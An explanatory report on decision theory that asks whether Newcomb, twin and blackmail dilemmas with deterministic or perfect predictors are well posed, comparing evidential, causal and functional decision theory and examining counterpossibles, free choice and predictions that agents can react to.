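# Are decision dilemmas with deterministic predictors well posed? Newcomb, blackmail and twin problems under logical determinism

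## What are these dilemmas, and what would make one ill-posed?

Decision theory studies how an agent, whether a person or a program, should choose among possible acts. In some of its problems, a predictor has worked out the agent's choice in advance and set the rewards accordingly. The best known is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Related problems replace the predictor with an exact copy of the agent, or with a blackmailer who picks victims by predicting who will pay.

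Most of the literature is about which act is rational, but a prior question is whether the problems make sense at all. Suppose the agent is deterministic and the predictor never errs. Then only one act is consistent with the facts. To say what the agent should do, we have to compare that act with others, but it is unclear what "if the agent had chosen otherwise" can mean when the agent could not have done so.

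### The problems and their payoffs

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

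| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two short arguments support opposite choices. Whatever the predictor did, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, as each column shows. But the predictor is reliable, so people who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

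Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists the conditions the set-up must meet to produce this conflict. The predictor belongs to the physical world and cannot see the future. It is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. The agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier thinking could causally influence the forecast. The agent also knows nothing about itself that suggests the predictor is more or less accurate in its own case. Neal does not consider a predictor that is certain to be right, on the ground that nobody could be sure of facing one, but the doubts about coherence are sharpest in that limiting case.

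Doubts about whether Newcomb's problem is well posed are nearly as old as the problem. Gardner's 1974 Scientific American column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, presented Nozick's comments on readers' letters. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Five proposed ways to cheat, thirteen called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that the predictor cannot exist because assuming it does leads to a contradiction.

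The second problem is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) makes the players identical deterministic agents who know they are identical but cannot communicate. The table gives one player's payoff.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
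|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting yields one unit more whatever the twin does. But the twins always act alike, so the payoffs 3 and 0 never occur, and the players get either 2 each or 1 each. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the twin plays the part of Newcomb's predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) uses payoffs of $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, which makes the twins' table identical to Newcomb's.

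In the blackmail problem, a perfect predictor threatens to release information, which would cost the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent pays it $1,000. It makes the threat only if it predicts that the agent would pay.

### The agent as a function

In each of these cases, the agent has a decision procedure A, a function that takes an observation x and returns an act A(x). The agent's policy is the whole function, which specifies an act for every observation the agent might make. In the standard Newcomb problem, the agent sees the same thing whatever the forecast, so a policy amounts to a single act. If both boxes were transparent, the agent might see the million or see it missing, and a policy would have to specify an act for each observation. With two acts available in each case, there would be four possible policies.

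A deterministic predictor is then anything that outputs A(x) before the agent acts. It might run a copy of the agent's program, simulate the agent's brain, or prove a theorem about either. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and add 6288 and 1048, they display 7336 without needing to exchange a signal. Yudkowsky and Soares use the term subjunctive dependence for this link between two processes that must agree because they compute the same function. The link weakens if one calculator is faulty, but one display remains good evidence about the other.

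Some accurate forecasters don't fit this model. Neal describes a predictor who sorts people into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and forecasts that each person will do what most members of their category have done before. Such a predictor can easily beat chance without computing anyone's decision procedure. Neal argues that nearly perfect accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts.

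### What the theories compare

The main decision theories all rank acts by expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. They differ in which probabilities they use. In the rules below, V is the value of the outcome and E is the expectation.

- Evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act a with the highest E[V | act = a, observation = x]. The agent supposes it has learned that it performs a, and asks how good that news would be.
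- Causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act a with the highest E[V | do(act = a), observation = x]. The agent asks what a would bring about, holding fixed whatever a does not cause.
- Functional decision theory (FDT) picks the act a with the highest E[V | do(A(x) = a)]. The agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure returned a on this input, wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure.

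The vertical bar marks ordinary conditioning, as in "the chance of rain given dark clouds". The operator "do", which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, marks an intervention. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains it through a list of equations, one for each variable, with causes on the right and effects on the left. Intervening on a variable means deleting its equation and replacing the variable with a constant in all the others. This changes the variable's effects but not its causes.

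Newcomb's problem shows how much hangs on where the intervention falls. Let T be 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 if it takes one, and let F be 1 if the predictor forecast two-boxing and 0 if it forecast one-boxing. The payoff, adapting Sjölander's equation, is

V = 1,000 × T + 1,000,000 × (1 − F).

With a perfect predictor, T and F each copy the output of A. An EDT agent leaves the equations alone, supposes that T is 0, and infers that F is 0 too. A CDT agent deletes the equation for T and sets T to 0, while F still copies whatever A returns. An FDT agent changes the output of A itself, so T and F change together. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe the assumption behind this step, that implementations of the same function have identical results as a matter of logic rather than causation, even in counterfactual reasoning.

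CDT and FDT can also be formulated differently. Lewis stated CDT without a "do" operator (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). He averaged an act's value over hypotheses about how outcomes depend causally on the agent's acts, weighting each hypothesis by its probability before the agent takes the act into account. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) formulates FDT so that the agent chooses its whole decision rule instead of one output. Neither change affects the verdict on the standard Newcomb problem.

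### The verdicts on Newcomb's problem

Take a predictor who is right 99% of the time. For EDT, one-boxing makes it 99% likely that the opaque box is full, and two-boxing makes it 99% likely that the box is empty:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So an agent following EDT takes one box, and would do so even if the predictor were much less accurate. If R is the predictor's accuracy, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever R × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which is true for any R above 0.5005.

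For CDT, let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Neither act changes p, since the predictor has finished its work:

- one box: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more whatever p is, and the predictor's accuracy does not affect the comparison. Causal decision theorists accept this even when the predictor is certain to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Howard Sobel for the view that such certainty does not change the character of the problem.

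FDT gives the same expected payoffs as EDT, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, but calculates them differently. The agent compares a world in which its procedure returns "one box", and the predictor has very probably forecast this, with a world in which its procedure returns "both". It therefore takes one box.

EDT and FDT recommend different choices once the agent can see the forecast. If both boxes are transparent and the million is visible, an EDT agent conditions on what it sees, compares $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking one, and takes both. An FDT agent still takes one box, as MacDermott and colleagues show, because its decision procedure's response to a full box also helps to determine whether the box is full.

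The twin problem divides the theories in the same way as Newcomb's problem. If p is now the probability that the twin cooperates, CDT gives cooperation a value of 2p and defection a value of 2p + 1, so a CDT agent defects. EDT and FDT give cooperation a value of 2 and defection a value of 1, so an agent following either theory cooperates. According to MacDermott and colleagues, CDT and FDT disagree about what counts as changing the agent's policy. Both twins run the same source code. We could change what the code turns into inside one machine, which leaves the other twin as it was, or everywhere, which changes the other twin too.

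According to Sjölander, which theory leaves its followers richer depends on how the predictor works. He imagines a policy-maker who could make a whole population follow one theory. Let Δ be the amount by which following CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. If the agents' beliefs are correct and the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to favour one box, followers of CDT do better only when Δ is smaller than the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, here 0.001. Δ might be zero if the predictor uses only age and education. If the forecast depends entirely on the agent's decision theory, Δ is 1 and followers of EDT end up much richer.

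### Physical and logical determinism

"The agent could not have chosen otherwise" can mean two things, and the difference matters for the rest of the subject.

Physical determinism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines it, is the claim that the way things are at one time fixes, as a matter of natural law, the way they go thereafter. The past and the laws together therefore fix what an agent chooses. If the agent had acted differently, either the past would have been different or a law would have failed. Both are strange things to suppose when analyzing a decision, but neither is contradictory. For example, we can consistently describe a world whose distant past differed slightly from ours.

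Logical determinism is the claim that an act is the output of a fixed function on a fixed input, so any other output is mathematically impossible, whatever the past had been. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if a decision function A returns "cooperate" on input x, a world where it returned "defect" on x is as impossible as one where 6288 and 1048 do not add up to 7336. A conditional that begins "if A(x) had been defect" therefore has an impossible "if" part, which makes it a counterpossible, and there is no agreed method for evaluating counterpossibles.

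Logical determinism does not guarantee physical determinism, or the reverse. A program computes a fixed function, but a cosmic ray may strike the chip that runs it and change what the machine does, so the value of A(x) doesn't settle the physical act. Conversely, a human brain might obey deterministic laws even though it is unclear which function the person implements or what counts as the input. Logical determinism applies to a person only after someone has identified that function and its input.

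The two also have different implications for whether a predictor could exist. Nozick observed in Gardner's column that determinism does not entail predictability even in principle, since the laws of nature might fix events in a way that no algorithm can calculate. Predictability does not entail determinism either, because a being that could look ahead in time might foresee an uncaused decision. But if the act is the output of a program that halts, the predictor can predict it by running the program.

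### Three tests

Here, a problem is well posed if its description is consistent, it fixes one outcome for each policy, and it gives a definite value to the acts not taken. These three tests are this report's own way of sorting the objections, not a standard list from the literature. They apply to complete histories, which include what the predictor forecast and what the agent saw, did and received.

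The description must be **consistent**, meaning that at least one complete history satisfies everything it stipulates. Newcomb's problem with an opaque box and a perfect predictor meets this condition, because there is a history in which the predictor forecasts one-boxing and fills the box, and the agent takes only that box and gets $1,000,000. Suppose instead that both boxes are transparent, and that the agent takes both on seeing the million but only one on seeing it missing. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it fills the box and the agent takes both. If it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty and the agent takes one. As Neal notes, no predictor can be right about such an agent, so no history satisfies a description that includes both this agent and a perfect predictor.

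**Determinacy.** Each policy must lead to exactly one outcome, or to exactly one set of probabilities if the predictor is fallible. This condition is stronger than consistency because it covers every policy the agent might have. The opaque-box problem passes again, since the policy of taking one box yields $1,000,000 and the policy of taking both yields $1,000. The transparent version fails for the contrary agent, and also for an agent who takes one box on seeing the million and both on seeing it missing. Either forecast would be correct for this second agent, who could therefore leave with $1,000,000 or $1,000, and the description doesn't determine which.

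For a dilemma to be well posed, its description must fix what the agent would have received from each option it did not choose. A choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill, with no predictor, meets this condition. An agent who takes the $100 would have been $99 poorer had it taken the $1, and EDT, CDT and FDT agree on this so long as nothing else varies with the act except through the act's own effects. The deterministic twin problem does not meet the condition, at least as described. Suppose both twins defect and receive 1. If the agent had cooperated and the twin's act had stayed the same, the agent would have received 0, but that payoff belongs to an outcome in which identical agents act differently. If the twin's act had changed too, the agent would have received 2, but then a fixed function would have returned something it cannot return. Soares and Fallenstein remark that the general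 question of what would happen if a deterministic procedure selected a different action "seems ill-defined" at a glance. Conditioning on cooperation does not avoid the problem, because an agent certain that it will defect gives cooperation a probability of zero, and the usual definition of conditional probability then involves dividing by zero.

Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and an opaque box passes the tests of consistency and determinacy, but CDT and FDT disagree about what the other choice would have paid. If an agent two-boxes and gets $1,000, CDT's intervention implies that one-boxing would have paid nothing, which requires the perfect predictor to have erred. FDT's intervention implies that one-boxing would have paid $1,000,000.

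## Does a perfect predictor leave anything to decide?

Causal and functional decision theory disagree about what the other choice would have paid, but both assume that the agent had another choice. Against an infallible predictor, even that is open to dispute. The argument that such an agent has nothing to decide has five steps:

1. The predictor has already made its forecast, and nothing the agent does now can change it.
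2. The predictor is infallible, so the forecast and the act match in every possible history.
3. Therefore only one act is compatible with the actual past.
4. An agent can choose only among acts that are possible for it, given the actual past.
5. Therefore the agent in front of the boxes has no choice to make.

Step 3 follows validly from steps 1 and 2, so a critic has to reject one of the premises. Let □ mean "in every possible history that shares the actual past", and suppose the forecast was one-boxing. Step 1 gives □(the forecast is one-boxing), and step 2 gives □(if the forecast is one-boxing, the agent takes one box). Together they entail □(the agent takes one box). The inference can look like a familiar fallacy because step 2 alone does not entail this conclusion, just as "necessarily, all bachelors are unmarried" does not entail that a particular bachelor could not have married.

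Step 2 requires the predictor's success to be lawlike, so that it would have continued in other circumstances. An unbroken record is not enough, because it could be due to luck. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) draw this distinction in *The philosopher's paradox*, and they agree with two-boxers about the lucky predictor, since past luck is no guide to the present forecast.

### Giving up the decision, or moving it

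Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, was the best-known convert to the view that there is no decision here. According to Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, Jeffrey described Newcomb's problem in 1983 as a science-fiction successor to the problem of predestination, and thought it might defeat Bayesian decision theory. By 2004 he no longer regarded it as a genuine decision problem. He compared Newcomb problems to Escher's drawing of a staircase on which someone who keeps climbing ends up back at the start. His objection, which does not depend on the predictor being perfect, was that people who face these problems have too much evidence about how their acts correlate with the state of the world to count as deciding.

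Anyone who accepts the five-step argument can still look for an earlier decision. Suppose a programmer writes a program to play the game, and an expert reads the code and fills the boxes accordingly. One-boxers and two-boxers would both tell the programmer to submit a program that takes one box, because submitting it causes the expert to put in the million. After that, the program just runs. On this view, the usual version of Newcomb's problem places the decision too late, and the person in front of the boxes is only carrying out an earlier choice.

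The same reasoning also rules out the earlier choice. If the past and the laws fix what an agent does in front of the boxes, a still earlier past fixed what it did when it wrote the program. It is also awkward to attribute an earlier choice to someone who had never thought about such problems before the predictor's interview. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who placed the decision at the time of the interview, conceded that being decided all along without having reflected "sounds strange".

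Viger and colleagues amend Spohn's proposal by treating the decision as a process that runs from the interview to the final act. They compare it to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, but a golfer who plans to stop at impact will hit the ball badly. Similarly, a player who is going to take both boxes at the last moment will already have shown the predictor signs of it. This explains why the final act matters to someone who wants the million, but it doesn't answer step 4, because with a perfect predictor the process can still end in only one way.

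### Is the set-up circular?

Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, reject the problem on different grounds, which apply however reliable the predictor is. They argue that nobody can understand the set-up. Someone who sees the boxes and has no belief about a prediction should obviously take both, so this is not yet Newcomb's problem. The agent must also believe that the predictor has forecast how many boxes it will take. If the forecast is about circumstances in which the agent would trivially take two, the agent can infer that the opaque box is empty, and again it should obviously take both. To avoid this, "how many boxes you will take" has to be short for "how many boxes you will take when you believe that the predictor has forecast how many boxes you will take". The longer phrase ends with the words that needed explaining, so we have to expand it again, without end.

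Maitzen and Wilson argue that the regress returns even if we drop the predictor and just tell the agent that the million is probable given one-boxing and improbable given two-boxing. The probability of the million given one-boxing is P(million and one-boxing) ÷ P(one-boxing), which is defined only if P(one-boxing) is above zero. A rational agent will give one-boxing a positive probability only if it already accepts that one-boxing makes the million probable, but it can accept this only if it already gives one-boxing a positive probability.

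The problem is circular, but it can still be understood. The equation x = 6 − x/2 also has x on both sides, and its solution is 4. An agent can likewise give one-boxing a probability of one half and, at the same time, give the million a high probability given one-boxing, even though neither belief comes first. A description can also refer to itself without containing a full copy of itself. For example, a program can read the finite sentence "the predictor has computed your output on this description" and return an act. The argument also implies that nobody understands the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a conclusion that is hard to accept but that Maitzen and Wilson endorse.

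Slezak agrees that the problem is circular but thinks the circle is intelligible and leads to a contradiction like that of the Liar sentence, "This sentence is false". In his schema, the agent chooses the opposite of whatever the demon predicts, and the demon predicts whatever the agent chooses, so the agent chooses the opposite of what it chooses. In the notation of the previous section, where T is 1 if the agent takes both boxes and F is 1 if the predictor forecast this, the two assumptions are T = 1 − F and F = T. No value of T satisfies both.

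But only F = T is part of Newcomb's problem, and on its own it has two solutions, F = T = 0 (one-boxing) and F = T = 1 (two-boxing). An agent who cannot see the forecast cannot follow the rule T = 1 − F. (Agents who can see it raise a separate difficulty.) Slezak's schema does capture the hope of winning $1,001,000, which requires T = 1 and F = 0.

Slezak's own proposal for an experiment also counts against the charge of incoherence. Electrical activity in the brain begins about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding to act. Slezak suggests connecting scalp electrodes to a computer that fills or empties the opaque box during that interval. If the signal reliably revealed the choice, a laboratory could run Newcomb's problem, which would be impossible if the problem were contradictory.

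### Two incompatible probability structures

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, also conclude that the problem is "not properly posed", but their reason is that it is ambiguous. The arguments for taking one box and for taking two assume different games. Each game splits the joint probability of the act and the forecast into two factors, one controlled by the agent and the other by the predictor.

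In the one-boxer's game, the factors are

P(T, F) = P(T) × P(F | T).

The agent sets P(T), the probability of each act. The predictor sets P(F | T), the probability of each forecast given the act. If the predictor is perfect, P(F | T) is 1 when F = T and 0 otherwise. If q is the probability that the agent takes both boxes, the expected payoff is 1,000,000 × (1 − q) + 1,000 × q. This is highest when q is 0, so the agent should take one box.

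In the two-boxer's game, the factors are

P(T, F) = P(F) × P(T | F).

Now the predictor sets P(F), and the agent sets P(T | F). Since the agent doesn't know the forecast, it acts with the same probabilities whatever the forecast is. If r is the probability of a one-box forecast, the expected payoff is 1,000,000 × r + 1,000 × q. The agent can't control r, so it should set q to 1 and take both boxes.

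The two games conflict because the second makes the act and the forecast statistically independent. A two-box forecast must then be equally probable whether the agent takes both boxes or one. If the predictor has accuracy α for both acts, those two probabilities are α and 1 − α, which are equal only when α is one half. For example, if an agent takes both boxes with probability 3/4 regardless of the forecast, no predictor can be right more than 75% of the time. Wolpert and Benford call the predictor's perfection a red herring because the conflict arises at almost any level of accuracy.

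The exception is when q is exactly 0 or 1, which is always the case for a deterministic agent. If the agent is certain to take one box and the predictor is certain to forecast it, act and forecast are trivially independent, and both ways of factoring the probabilities describe the situation correctly. The games still differ in what happens when the agent changes its strategy. In the one-boxer's game with a perfect predictor, changing q from 0 to 1 also changes r from 1 to 0, whereas in the two-boxer's game r stays the same.

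This makes it hard to accept Wolpert and Benford's claim that their solution needs no concept of causality. Any joint distribution can be factored either way. The games differ in which factor stays fixed when the agent changes its own, and causal models are designed to answer that kind of question. Causal decision theorists can also deny that they assume statistical independence. If an earlier brain state produces both the act and the forecast, the two match closely, but an intervention on the act does not change the forecast, which is enough for CDT to recommend taking both boxes.

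The two-boxer's game fits one case exactly. Suppose the player falls ill after the interview and sends a friend, whom the predictor has never assessed. The friend's act is independent of the forecast, so Viger and colleagues, who devised the case, agree that the friend should take both boxes.

Wolpert and Benford's analysis has no time variable, so it would be the same if the "prediction" came after the choice and the predictor just watched. A two-boxer would then be assuming that the agent can hide its choice completely. Wolpert and Benford use this reversal to make the incompatible assumptions easier to see, and do not say which game is right.

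### Could the past have been different?

In *Contingent free choice*, Fourny (2019) takes the disagreement to be about what it means to choose freely. He writes A > Q for "if A were the case, Q would be the case", and follows Lewis in evaluating this conditional at the closest possible world where A is true.

Under **independent free choice**, an act makes no difference to anything outside its causal future. For every available act Aᵢ and every fact Q about the past, Q is true if and only if Aᵢ > Q is true. The forecast is a fact about the past, so it would have been the same whatever the agent did, as CDT assumes.

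**Contingent free choice** requires only that, for each act the agent considers, there is some possible world in which it performs that act. The past of that world may differ from ours. This leaves room for a further assumption, that the predictor is right in every possible world:

Aᵢ > (the predictor forecast Aᵢ), for every act Aᵢ.

Under this assumption, if an agent that takes one box had instead taken both, the predictor would have foreseen that and left the opaque box empty. The forecast depends on the act counterfactually but not causally, so no signal travels backwards in time.

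Fourny's distinction gives a way to resist the five-step argument. According to step 4, an act is possible only if it occurs in some history with the actual past. Defenders of contingent free choice can accept steps 1 to 3 and reject step 4, because on their view "I could have done otherwise" requires only a history with a different past. They must then accept that the past depends counterfactually on present choices. Lewis's usual ranking of worlds excludes this dependence, because it treats worlds with a small miracle just before the act as closer than worlds with a different past. Fourny considers both notions of free choice reasonable and does not argue that Newcomb's story requires either.

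Contingent free choice is easier to defend under physical determinism than under logical determinism, because only physical determinism allows worlds with a different past where the same agent takes both boxes. Under logical determinism, we can still describe worlds where the agent runs a different function, but in those worlds the choice is made by another decision procedure.

### Options that are open as far as the agent knows

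Another reply to step 4 is that deliberation depends more on the agent not knowing what she will do than on there being alternative histories. In *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Fernandes (2016) considers Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. On an account that Fernandes bases on the work of Isaac Levi and Tomis Kapitan, both options appear open to Tamsin partly because nothing she believes rules either out, even if some fact unknown to her has already settled what she will do.

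An agent facing a perfect predictor is in the same position. It knows that F = T, but not whether both are 0 or both are 1. If "possible" in step 4 means "not ruled out by what the agent believes", both acts are possible and step 5 does not follow. Levi's own view is stricter: deliberating agents cannot properly assign any probabilities to their own decisions, so they would lack the P(T) in the one-boxer's game. Fernandes finds this too strong, since people can usefully estimate what they will decide while still making up their minds.

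James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist, has a different reply, which also answers Jeffrey's complaint about too much evidence. As Fernandes explains it, Joyce takes a decision to be a self-fulfilling belief. Deciding to go to bed is forming the belief that one is deciding to go to bed, much as saying "I promise" is making a promise. Evidence about what an agent will decide never "hems in" the agent, because the decision overrides that evidence. On this account, people in Newcomb problems do make decisions, however much they know about how their acts correlate with the contents of the box.

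Fernandes objects that a self-confirming belief is at most justified once the agent holds it, which does not justify forming it. If Tamsin can pick which of two such beliefs to form, she can already believe at will, and that is at least as puzzling as the freedom Joyce wants to explain. The ignorance account avoids this objection, but it implies that an agent who works out its own choice in advance loses its options, whereas on Joyce's account the agent keeps them.

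Ignorance is enough to make deliberation possible, but it doesn't determine what the other act would have paid. Before choosing, an agent can reason that if it takes both boxes, it will find only $1,000, and so work out which of two histories it would turn out to be in. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Viger and colleagues quote, thought such conditionals were the right guide to action. He allowed that someone who has taken one box may be entitled, by the rules of English, to say that taking both would have paid more, but he regarded this as a remark about how we use counterfactuals. Causal decision theorists think the counterfactual should guide the choice, and the agent's earlier ignorance doesn't help settle which view is right.

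### From 99.9% to 100%

The five-step argument applies only if the predictor cannot err. At 99.9% accuracy, either act is compatible with the forecast, so step 3 fails. It would be odd if a genuine decision vanished when the last tenth of a percentage point of error did. The expected payoffs certainly show no break. For EDT, the advantage of one-boxing at accuracy R is $2,000,000 × R − $1,001,000:

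| Accuracy | EDT's advantage for one box | CDT's advantage for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $979,000 | $1,000 |
| 99.9% | $997,000 | $1,000 |
| 100% | $999,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxers and one-boxers have both argued from the continuity between perfect and nearly perfect prediction. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who gave a classic defence of two-boxing in 1978, said that their argument goes through "unchanged" when the predictor is perfect. Viger and colleagues argue in the opposite direction, from perfect prediction to imperfect. With a perfect predictor nobody can ever receive $1,001,000, so they think it is clear that a one-boxer who had taken both boxes would have received $1,000. Since a predictor who is right 99% of the time differs only slightly, they conclude that the same counterfactual holds except in the rare cases of error. They also cite Arif Ahmed, who rejects the compromise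 view that one-boxing is rational only when prediction is perfect.

Nozick never settled on a treatment of Newcomb's problem that satisfied everyone. He returned to it in 1974 and 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). In 1993 he analyzed the conflicting intuitions using a "decision value" that depends partly on the agent's confidence in the predictor. The verdict can therefore change as confidence grows, without a special rule for certainty.

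Continuity is good evidence that the *advice* should not change suddenly when the predictor's accuracy reaches 100%, but weaker evidence that the problem remains well posed there. The fraction x/x equals 1 for every x other than zero and is undefined at zero, although we may separately decide to give it the value 1 there too. Similarly, a history in which the agent takes both boxes and finds the million is improbable at 99.9% accuracy and impossible at 100%, but CDT's calculation uses that history in both cases.

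A small chance of error does not resolve the problem of logical determinism either. Suppose the predictor computes A(x) perfectly but misplaces the money once in a thousand games. Both payoffs are now possible for either act, but A still returns only one output on x. Supposing that A returns the other output is as problematic as before, which suggests that the predictor was not the source of the problem.

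### Every deterministic choice has impossible branches

Nate Soares generalizes this point in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An anonymous correspondent suspected that many problems with perfect predictors are internally inconsistent, which would make any theory's recommendations in them irrelevant. Soares agrees that these problems have inconsistent branches but says that every decision problem does. If an agent and its universe are deterministic, the agent will perform only one of its "possible" acts, and a sufficiently full description of the agent and universe contradicts all the others.

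A program can choose between $1 and $100, with no predictor involved, by calculating the value of each option and returning the one with the higher value. Given its code, it takes $1 in no possible history. If step 4 were right, the program would have had no choice, and neither would any deterministic agent in any situation. MIRI presents this as how decisions work. The purpose of comparing the options is to make it contradictory for the program to return the worse one.

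Soares adds an example in which the agent's decision theory determines whether the description is consistent. An agent may take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of striking its brain, which would reverse its choice and leave it with $1,000 in hospital costs. The agent is told that it takes the $100 if and only if the ray strikes. An EDT agent reasons that taking the $100 would be a sign of having been hit, for a net loss of $900, so it takes the $1 and the description is true. A CDT agent takes the $100 even when no ray strikes, which makes the description false. We therefore can't always tell whether a problem is consistent without specifying the agent's decision theory.

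An opponent can accept the consequence and say that determinism abolishes all choice. Viger and colleagues note that Newcomb's problem is incoherent, or needs a supernatural predictor, on libertarian views of free will that make a decision completely independent of earlier events. But this objection is about free will in general, so it gives no reason to reject Newcomb's problem while accepting the choice between $1 and $100.

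The two problems still differ, because everyone agrees on what the impossible branch would have paid the program, but not on what it would have paid the agent in Newcomb's problem. Soares thinks that any deterministic agent has to imagine impossibilities when it deliberates, and that the dispute between CDT and FDT is over which ones.

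## Can a prediction stay correct once the agent can react to it?

An agent that cannot see the forecast acts the same way whatever the forecast is, so a perfect predictor only has to match that act. If the agent can see the forecast, its act may change in response, which makes accurate prediction impossible for some agents and trivially easy for others.

### Accuracy as an equation

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor fills the second box if and only if it expects one-boxing. As before, F stands for the forecast and T for the act, with 0 for one box and 1 for both. An agent that sees the million can infer that F is 0, and an agent that sees an empty box can infer that F is 1. Let h(F) be the act that the agent performs after forecast F. A perfect predictor needs F = T, so it has to find a forecast for which

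F = h(F).

A solution, called a fixed point, is a prediction that remains true after the agent has responded to it. With an opaque box, h(F) is the same for both forecasts, so there is always exactly one solution. With transparent boxes, h can be any of the four functions from {0, 1} to {0, 1}, one for each of the agent's four policies.

| Policy | Forecast of one-boxing (box full) | Forecast of two-boxing (box empty) | Consistent histories | Payoff |
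|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | Takes one: forecast right | Takes one: forecast wrong | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | Takes both: forecast wrong | Takes both: forecast right | 1 | $1,000 |
| One-box only if full | Takes one: forecast right | Takes both: forecast right | 2 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| One-box only if empty | Takes both: forecast wrong | Takes one: forecast wrong | 0 | None |

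The transparent problem failed the tests of determinacy and consistency for the last two policies. One-boxing only if the box is full has two fixed points (non-uniqueness), while one-boxing only if the box is empty has none (non-existence).

Non-uniqueness is easy to overlook because the prediction is correct in both histories. But it affects the sensible policy of leaving the $1,000 behind when the million is there and taking it when the million is not. FDT recommends this policy in the version of the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares analyze.

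Allowing the predictor a few errors does not help. Suppose we require only that the box is full 99% of the time when the agent takes one box, and empty 99% of the time when it takes both. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, an agent that one-boxes when the box is empty and two-boxes when it is full violates this requirement too. Every forecast about this agent is wrong, so the predictor's accuracy is zero whatever method it uses. But even a predictor that tosses a coin will always be right about an agent that one-boxes when the box is full and two-boxes when it is empty. A perfect record is therefore no evidence of skill when agents can see the forecast.

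### The paradox of predictability

Philosophers were discussing contrary agents before Nozick published Newcomb's problem. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every particle, and could therefore calculate the whole future. In the 1960s Michael Scriven argued that even in a deterministic world nobody could predict a person who was set on avoiding prediction and could work out what the predictor would say.

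The agent that reacts to the prediction doesn't have to be a person. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box flashes red if it is fed the prediction that it will flash green, and green if it is fed the prediction that it will flash red. It is deterministic and easy to build, yet a predictor that has to feed its prediction into the box can't be right, however much it knows.

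Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, express the puzzle as an equation. The predictor must make its prediction P equal to the action A. The contrary device sets A = not-P, so the predictor would have to solve P = not-P, which has no solution. They contrast this with a "fatalist" device that carries out whatever prediction it receives. The equation then becomes P = P, which every prediction solves. The two devices behave like the last two policies in the table.

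Most of the ways an agent could react to a prediction leave the predictor at least one correct announcement, which suggests that solvable cases are less exceptional than Rummens and Cuypers think. If the predictor announces one of n possible acts, and the agent can respond to each announcement with any of the n, there are nⁿ possible policies. A policy has no fixed point, meaning that no announcement would be correct, if the agent responds to every announcement with a different act from the one announced. There are (n − 1)ⁿ such policies, so their share of the total is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 25% for two acts, about 30% for three, and never more than about 37%. This count doesn't measure how common each policy is in practice, and an agent that wants to escape prediction will pick a policy with no fixed point.

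The contrary device is compatible with determinism. Suppose the predictor announces 0 whenever it cannot find a solution. The device then outputs 1, and anyone who knows the set-up, including the predictor, can work this out in advance. But the predictor cannot correctly announce 1, because the device would then output 0. Rummens and Cuypers explain the difficulty by counting equations. The past fixes both the prediction P and the device's output A, which gives two equations for two unknowns. Requiring P = A adds a third equation, and the three may have no solution. An observer outside the universe can always set its prediction equal to A, because that prediction is a separate unknown that has no effect on the device.

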